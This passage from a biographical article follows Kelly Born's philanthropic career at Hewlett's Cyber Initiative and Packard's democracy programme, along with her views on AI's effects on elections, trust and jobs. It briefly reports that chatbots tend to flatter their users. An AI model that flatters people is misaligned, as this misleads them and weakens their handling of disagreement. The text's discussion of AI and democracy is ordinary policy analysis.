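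Since 2016 the debate about disinformation had concentrated on foreign governments, bots and fake accounts. Born's more useful observation in the article was that "domestic influencers", real people posting under their own names, had taken over during the previous year, spreading false stories about the pandemic and the election. This is a difficulty for the approach she had favoured in 2020, because a well-known politician who tells millions of followers that an election was stolen is not hiding his identity and needs no bots. A platform can penalise him for repeating the claim, but it first has to decide that the claim is false. Born surveyed options for reform and concluded that no single policy would be enough, much as she had argued in a 2018 commentary for the same publisher.

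### The last years of the Cyber Initiative

Three days after the article appeared, Born returned to Hewlett as director of the Cyber Initiative. Eli Sugarman, who had run it for six years, was leaving for the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions. Hewlett had always meant the initiative to be temporary and planned to close it at the end of 2023, so Kramer welcomed Born for its "last lap".

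The initiative began in March 2014. Governments and companies were spending heavily on computer security, but few people understood both the technology and the policy, and hardly any foundations were paying to train more. Hewlett wanted to create a field of such experts, and defined cyber policy broadly to include encryption, surveillance and privacy. It funded research institutions, university courses for new specialists, and what it called translation, which meant making technical research usable by officials, journalists and the public. It took no position on what the resulting policies should be.

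Born inherited most of this strategy. When Hewlett renewed the initiative in 2017, it had moved from small grants to many think tanks towards larger and longer grants to a few. Two of the awards made while she was director followed that pattern:

- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $3 million over three years in March 2022, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. This renewed support for a project, begun in January 2020, on how AI changes cybersecurity and how attackers might exploit AI systems. It brought the total to $5 million, CSET announced.
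- The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, received $1 million for 2022, partly for its task force on ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock up a victim's data until the victim pays. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Hewlett Foundation Cyber Initiative Renews Commitment* (2022), Born praised its "critical bridging role" between Silicon Valley and Washington.

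The clearest change in these years was the decision to fund colleges that mainly serve minority students. The initiative at first sought diversity of gender, geography and political outlook, and it added race after Hewlett started a racial justice programme in 2020. In 2022 and 2023 it gave $5 million to $6 million each to Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College. Florida A&M planned a cyber policy institute leading to a master's degree, and Turtle Mountain, a tribal college in North Dakota, planned a bachelor's degree in cyber law and policy. Born directed the initiative when these grants began, but she had left by the time Hewlett announced them in March 2023, and the announcement does not mention her. Born, Sugarman and the foundation's wider change of priorities probably all contributed to the grants.

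Born's new job made her responsible for a programme that supported colleagues she had recently worked with at Stanford. Kramer described the Stanford centre as one of the initiative's "anchor grantees", and it went on receiving money from Hewlett. According to the Hewlett Foundation, the Internet Observatory got $350,000 in March 2022, partly for the Election Integrity Partnership, and the centre itself got $100,000 from the Cyber Initiative that July. Hewlett disclosed both grants, which were small beside the $15 million of 2014. The field has so few experts and funders that people often move between the two groups, but outsiders have no way to tell how Born and Hewlett handled her ties to the centre.

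She had a similar double role as a board member of the CyberPeace Institute, a nonprofit that helps vulnerable communities deal with cyberattacks and documents violations of international law online. Hewlett, Mastercard, Microsoft and the Ford Foundation provided its seed money in 2019, according to CyberPeace Institute records. Sugarman had been on its first executive board, according to Mastercard's *CyberPeace Institute to Support Victims Harmed by Escalating Conflicts in Cyberspace*, so Born's seat may well have come with the Hewlett job. The institute says no funder directs it. A board seat lets a funder see closely how a grantee is doing, but it also makes the funder partly responsible for the work it has to judge.

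Born continued to discuss regulation in public. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *For the Good of Society*, she and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had been her colleague at Stanford, considered whether technology companies can regulate themselves or need oversight from governments or independent bodies.

### From $130 million to $160 million

Accounts of the initiative's size range from $130 million to more than $160 million, mainly because it kept growing. Hewlett committed $20 million in March 2014 and added $45 million that November, split equally among Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* put the 2017 renewal at $50 million over five years. The renewal brought the total above $130 million, but these three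 sums add up to only $115 million, so the total must include other money that Hewlett did not itemise.

Born's biography as director used the $130 million figure. By March 2023 Hewlett was citing $150 million, as does her Packard Foundation biography, and the Paris Peace Forum's entry *Eli Sugarman* lists $160 million. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) put the final total at $163.6 million, made up of $157 million in 344 grants and $6.6 million in contracts. The grants to the four colleges, which together came to more than $20 million, could explain much of the late rise. All these figures cover ten years, and Born was in charge for about two of them.

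### How the initiative ended

Born left for Packard in January 2023, a year before the initiative was due to end. Sugarman came back to lead it through its last months, and it closed on schedule that December.

Hewlett had commissioned Informing Change, a consulting firm, to evaluate the whole programme in summer 2022, while Born was still director. The evaluators found a larger and better connected field. More students were taking cyber policy courses, and journalists understood the subject better. They also found that employers still had little demand for cyber policy graduates, and that it was unclear whether the think tanks could replace Hewlett's money. Some interviewees wished the grants to minority-serving colleges had come sooner.

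Much of this evidence came from interviews with grantees, Hewlett's staff and consultants, and other funders. Grantees have good reason to praise a foundation that funded them, although these grantees did complain about the timing of its grants. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation called its programme "indispensable" to building the field, but conceded that it could not easily prove this because interest in cybersecurity was rising anyway. It concluded that it had both created interest and benefited from a rise that was already under way.

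That is believable. Brest and Born had asked investors to consider whether someone else would have supplied the money, and the initiative does fairly well on that test. Hewlett was almost the only large foundation in the field, so many of its grantees had nowhere similar to go. But some interviewees thought its very large early grants had kept other funders away by making their help look unnecessary. If they were right, another funder would have supported part of what Hewlett paid for. The evaluation also does not separate Born's two years from Sugarman's longer tenure, and the universities and think tanks at the centre of the programme were mostly in place before she arrived.

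Hewlett returned to the subject in July 2026 with a $100 million programme on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100 Million Initiative Supporting Quantum and Emerging Technology Security* (2026) describes it as continuing the Cyber Initiative's work. Sugarman is leading the programme's start-up phase, according to Quantum Computing Report.

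The Stanford centre continued after Born left, but its Internet Observatory lost most of its leaders and staff. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, an entry in a database of influential people and organisations, lists the Observatory as dismantled in June 2024. Stanford denied that it was shutting the Observatory down, said work on child safety and other online harms would continue under new leadership, and objected to the lawsuits and congressional investigations aimed at its researchers. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had accused the Observatory of helping the government censor conservatives during the 2020 election, which its researchers denied. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, called the news a victory for free speech.

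## Directing the Packard Foundation's democracy programme, since 2023

Born left Hewlett to become the first director of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's Democracy, Rights, and Governance initiative. The foundation announced her appointment on 18 January 2023. It was fairly new to her subject. For six decades it had mainly funded science, conservation, reproductive health, and work with children and families, according to its *Packard CC Director Position Description* (2026).

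In the announcement, the Packard Foundation tied the job to a strategic framework it had published two months earlier. The framework described the foundation's causes as connected and American democracy as "an accelerant to progress" on all of them. Packard would therefore try to strengthen the political system instead of backing particular policies. In a June 2024 Q&A with Born, the foundation gave a more practical reason: its grantees often relied on advocacy and community organising, which depend on a working democracy. Born's example was child care, which she said had broad support in both parties but had made no progress because of gridlock. Kramer had made much the same argument when Hewlett's board interviewed him about a decade earlier.

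The Packard Foundation may have begun funding democracy work before it had a programme for it. In its *2025 Impact Report*, published in 2026, the foundation's president, Nancy Lindborg, wrote that it had added democracy "five years ago", or about 2021. Born's job was to turn this early interest into a strategy.

### From elections to causes, and back to elections

Born's first program officer was Benjamin Chou, who had worked on democracy grants in Houston and, before that, for the county's elections department. While they were still deciding on the strategy, Packard made grants to support a safe and accurate 2024 election. From 2025, its grants were to address the underlying causes of democratic dysfunction.

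Born described four kinds of work in the June 2024 article. Packard would support religious, veteran and business leaders who could promote democratic values among their followers, and it would help government institutions work better. It would also look for responsible ways to use new technologies, including AI, and develop a long-term vision of what American democracy should become. By October the foundation had combined technology and the long-term vision into one objective. The Packard Foundation's *Democracy, Rights, and Governance Initiative Overview* (2024) also ruled out "elections-related work".

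The plan put culture first because Packard expected reforms to elections, the media and government to be easier once more people supported democratic values. At Hewlett, Born had worked directly on some of those reforms, including redistricting and ranked choice voting. Packard's order is plausible, since a reform that half the country sees as a trick may not last. But values change slowly and for many reasons, so it will be even harder to tell what Packard's grants contributed than it was at Hewlett.

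The work on government was still "in development" in 2024 but had become more specific by April 2026. According to the Packard Foundation's *Democracy, Rights, and Governance Initiative* (2026), the initiative was supporting groups that help the federal government hire and keep staff, use new technology and respond to the public. Since announcing Born's appointment, Packard had described the democracy it wanted as "pro-equity". The new text dropped that phrase and called the initiative nonpartisan, wording that a conservative partner would find easier to accept.

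In June 2026 Packard returned to elections. The Packard Foundation reported that it had given $7.5 million to protect that year's vote, alongside other donors, because federal cuts to election security had left dangerous gaps. It named two of the recipients:

- The Center for Internet Security runs a network through which election offices share warnings about cyberattacks and physical threats. Packard partly credited the network's training for the quick response to a bomb threat that closed a polling place in San Jose in 2024.
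- The Election Security Exchange, which began in January 2026, tells local officials what a particular threat means for them and what to do about it.

Packard presented this money as a complement to its long-term work, but it was also an exception to the 2024 rule. That rule made sense while someone else was paying to keep elections secure. Once the federal government withdrew part of its support, a private grant was more likely to fund work that would not otherwise have happened, which is what Brest and Born had asked of investors.

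Packard awarded $322 million in grants in 2025, of which $86 million went to its "Build Just Societies" goal. That goal covers more than democracy, so the democracy initiative's grants totalled at most $86 million. The median Packard grant that year, across all programmes, was $240,000. Lindborg singled out two democracy grantees without giving amounts. The Trust for Civic Life pays for local projects that bring together people who disagree, such as building trails and playgrounds. Future Caucus trains young lawmakers from different parties to negotiate with each other. Lindborg wrote that early results showed its members were more likely to advance bipartisan bills that become law. This is encouraging, but lawmakers who join such a group were probably already more willing to work across parties.

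The initiative belongs to Packard's Just Societies department. In February 2026, Packard formally appointed the department's vice president, Ruth Levine, to also lead its work on families and communities, which she had been running on an interim basis for about a year. The initiative kept its three priorities after her appointment.

### AI as a question about democracy

AI was formally a small part of the programme, but it came to dominate what Born said in public. In *Will Generative AI Make or Break Democracy?*, Born (2023) compared generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to the arrival of the internet. She separated its direct effects on elections and government from its indirect effects on jobs, public trust and the information that voters receive. A program that helped a legislature draw fairer districts could also help the party in power protect its seats. Born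 warned that campaigns and foreign governments would be able to test and tailor persuasive falsehoods cheaply, though she added that it remained to be seen whether this would be a "game-changer". She applied her earlier midstream argument to AI-generated content. Someone still had to distribute the material, so she wanted AI companies and social media platforms to work together against it.

By October 2025, when Project Syndicate distributed another of her commentaries to newspapers, including the Taipei Times, she had expanded the two categories into a set of concentric circles. She went through them in December with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*, an episode of his podcast. From the centre outward, with an example of each, they are:

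1. Elections: understaffed election offices use AI to choose polling places and check mailing addresses.
2. Government: Michigan introduced an automated system in 2013 to screen unemployment claims, and its errors drove some claimants into bankruptcy.
3. Political participation: when a federal agency invites comments on a draft rule, people can use chatbots to flood it with plausible letters.
4. Information: convincing fake videos lead people to doubt genuine ones.
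5. Social and economic conditions: workers who lose their jobs to AI may lose political influence along with their income.
6. Geopolitics: the fear of falling behind China discourages the United States from regulating its own companies.
7. Catastrophic risk: someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon.

Born told Mounk that discussions of AI and democracy are confusing because people jump between these levels without noticing. The circles help someone worried about forged campaign videos and someone worried about mass unemployment see that they are discussing different problems. But the circles don't rank problems by size or likelihood, and problems in the outer ones can affect the centre directly. For instance, a wave of layoffs could decide the next election.

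Her scheme resembles one that George and Klaus, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, published a few weeks later. *AI and Democracy* (2026) identifies four areas, with geopolitics as background: elections, public deliberation, government services, and social and economic conditions. Born's main addition is the outermost circle, which brings people who work on catastrophic risk into a conversation about democracy.

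The two accounts differ on Romania, where a court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election. In her October commentary, Born called this "the first unequivocal example of AI's impact". George and Klaus wrote that a Russian operation "reportedly" influenced the vote using AI and other digital tools. Their more careful wording is better, because an operation that combined several tools does not show what AI alone contributed.

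### Why cynicism worries her more than persuasion

Born told Mounk that she was less concerned than most people about AI-made content changing votes. She said most Americans are so polarized that a fake video is unlikely to move them to the other side, though a new conspiracy theory might still win people over.

Born worried more about what she called "learned nihilism". If fakes are common enough, people may stop trying to work out what is true, even if they don't believe any particular fake. A politician caught taking a bribe on a genuine recording could say that AI had made it, and voters who had seen many fakes might shrug. Researchers call the politician's advantage the liar's dividend. She compared the result to Russian propaganda, which produces so much noise that nobody can make sense of events.

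She was also concerned about the quality of knowledge. A search engine offers several results to compare, while a voice assistant usually gives one answer, which can make a disputed question look settled. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, and Born wondered whether people who grow up with them will learn to handle disagreement. She was cautious about studies linking chatbot use to mental decline, some of which have disputed methods, and said the effect depends on how people use the tools.

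The 2024 elections give some support to her view on persuasion. George and Klaus noted that AI's influence that year had fallen short of fears of widespread damage, and that some observers considered the earlier warnings "overblown". But her polarization argument works best for a presidential race, where most voters know which side they are on. It is weaker for a primary or a local referendum, where party loyalty gives them less guidance. The study she published three months later also lists real-time personalised persuasion on a massive scale among the capabilities that seem new. Her worry about nihilism is reasonable, but it has about as little direct evidence behind it as the worry about persuasion, which she played down. She described to Mounk how nihilism might spread but offered no measurement showing that it had.

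Born considered jobs the biggest question. Forecasts of job losses varied so widely that it was hard to plan, and she said nobody had a good plan. She discussed giving citizens a share of the returns from AI, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue, and giving workers more say over how employers use the technology. She had also returned to the scenario planning of her consulting years, this time for people working on democracy. Her group tried to imagine versions of 2050 that went well. They found only one that combined heavy use of AI with some dignity for people without ordinary jobs, and it relied on people serving their communities.

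Asked about policy, Born told Mounk that 15 or 20 ideas were under serious discussion and that she saw real consensus on three:

- Transparency, from the resources that data centres use to the data behind a model and its effects on people once it is in use.
- Privacy, including limits on how companies and governments use personal data to draw conclusions about people.
- Restrictions on government use, with bans on mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring, in which the state rates its citizens' behaviour.

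### *AI and Democracy*

The best evidence for that consensus is *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), a study that Packard released on 20 March 2026. The three interviewed 40 funders, researchers, advocates and technologists in the summer and autumn of 2025. Michelle Shevin had worked at the Ford Foundation, and Born and Fiona Kirby were Packard employees. *AI and Democracy* lists the participants but does not attribute statements to individuals.

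The interviewees did not agree on what "AI" or "democracy" meant. Some used "AI" to mean a piece of software, such as a program that decides who receives benefits, while others meant the industry or a change in the whole economy. They also disagreed about how much would change. One expected that within about 20 years "essentially every institution that predates AI will cease to exist", while others were still trying to reform existing institutions.

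Shevin and colleagues mainly concluded that AI speeds up changes already under way in a society with low trust, high inequality and a weak government. They suggested choosing a response based on whether the harm is familiar or new. Enforcing existing civil rights law may be enough if a bank's software discriminates against Black applicants, but regulators may need new powers if thousands of AI agents can coordinate without human direction.

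Participants' most persistent concern was concentrated power, because six to eight companies dominate the chips, computing capacity and data on which AI depends. Few participants raised jobs without prompting, fewer than Born's own view would suggest. When the subject did come up, several complained that most of the data on it came from AI companies and consulting firms. Several were cautiously optimistic that AI could help government cope with its own complexity. According to the study, agencies would first have to buy AI carefully, disclose how they used it and give people a way to challenge mistakes.

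On regulation, the study found strong agreement on privacy, transparency, and access to justice with a real chance to appeal. Privacy and transparency were also on the list Born gave Mounk. The study treats her third item, limits on government use, separately, as one of several conditions for using AI well in government. Interviewees disagreed about liability, antitrust, universal basic income and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. Most wanted federal legislation but did not expect it soon.

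The paper's advice to funders resembles Born's earlier work on disinformation. It recommends paying for forecasting, and for independent measurement, because regulators cannot act on harms that nobody has measured. It also urges funders concerned with present harms, such as biased benefit systems, to cooperate with those concerned with catastrophic risk. Both groups want regulation, so they could pursue shared measures without first agreeing on which danger is worse. The paper advises funders of public-interest technology to support projects beyond the pilot stage. Its appendix, which the Packard Foundation describes as covering more than 130 organisations in 17 categories, is a practical starting point for funders new to the subject.

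The study is good evidence of what people already working on AI and democracy think, but it can't establish a consensus that includes their opponents. Packard commissioned the interviews, and at least ten of the 40 interviewees worked for other funders, including Sugarman at Hewlett. The authors acknowledged that they had interviewed no venture capitalists or "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and only a few people aligned with the federal administration. These groups are the most likely to oppose regulation. The interviews were a few months old when the study appeared, and the authors added a note that AI systems had since become better at carrying out tasks on their own, which they thought made questions of oversight more urgent.

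### Taking positions

Just before she listed the three measures, Born told Mounk that "in our work in philanthropy, we don't take policy positions". She said it would be odd to support democracy and then arrive with all the answers.

Her commentaries are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of that statement. The 2023 commentary is mild. According to the summary above the article, the use of AI in electoral politics must be "carefully regulated", but in her last paragraph she asks only that its impact be "carefully considered". Two years later, signing as Packard's director, she was much more direct. She called for strong privacy protections, limits on police use of real-time facial recognition, and public AI infrastructure, meaning open models and affordable computing power that civil society could use. She also wrote that "liability regimes are needed" for cases where AI wrongly denies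 people jobs, loans or benefits. Her interviewees disagreed about liability, among other subjects, so she was not simply reporting a consensus.

Born's statement to Mounk and her commentaries fit together best if the statement is about Packard's grantmaking. The foundation can pay for research and policy work by people who disagree about the details, without endorsing a bill or requiring grantees to support one. Born's commentaries name broad kinds of law and leave the drafting to legislators. Hewlett's Madison Initiative had made a similar distinction, staying neutral on most policies but not on reforms to the democratic process. Still, a grantee who opposes new liability rules would know the director's view and might reasonably wonder whether it matters. It would be more accurate to say that Packard endorses no particular legislation and that Born favours regulation.

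According to Humanity AI's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, Packard is a founding partner of Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million collaboration to fund work on AI. Its other members include the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Goldberg, Humanity AI's executive director, was one of the 40 people interviewed for Born's study. The study recommended this sort of coordination, but Born's part in Packard's decision to join is not documented.

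On 9 November 2026 the Packard Foundation announced on its *Insights* page that Born had become its senior advisor on artificial intelligence. A week later it named a new director for its California Communities programme but had not announced one for democracy, so it is unclear whether Born still directs the democracy initiative as well.
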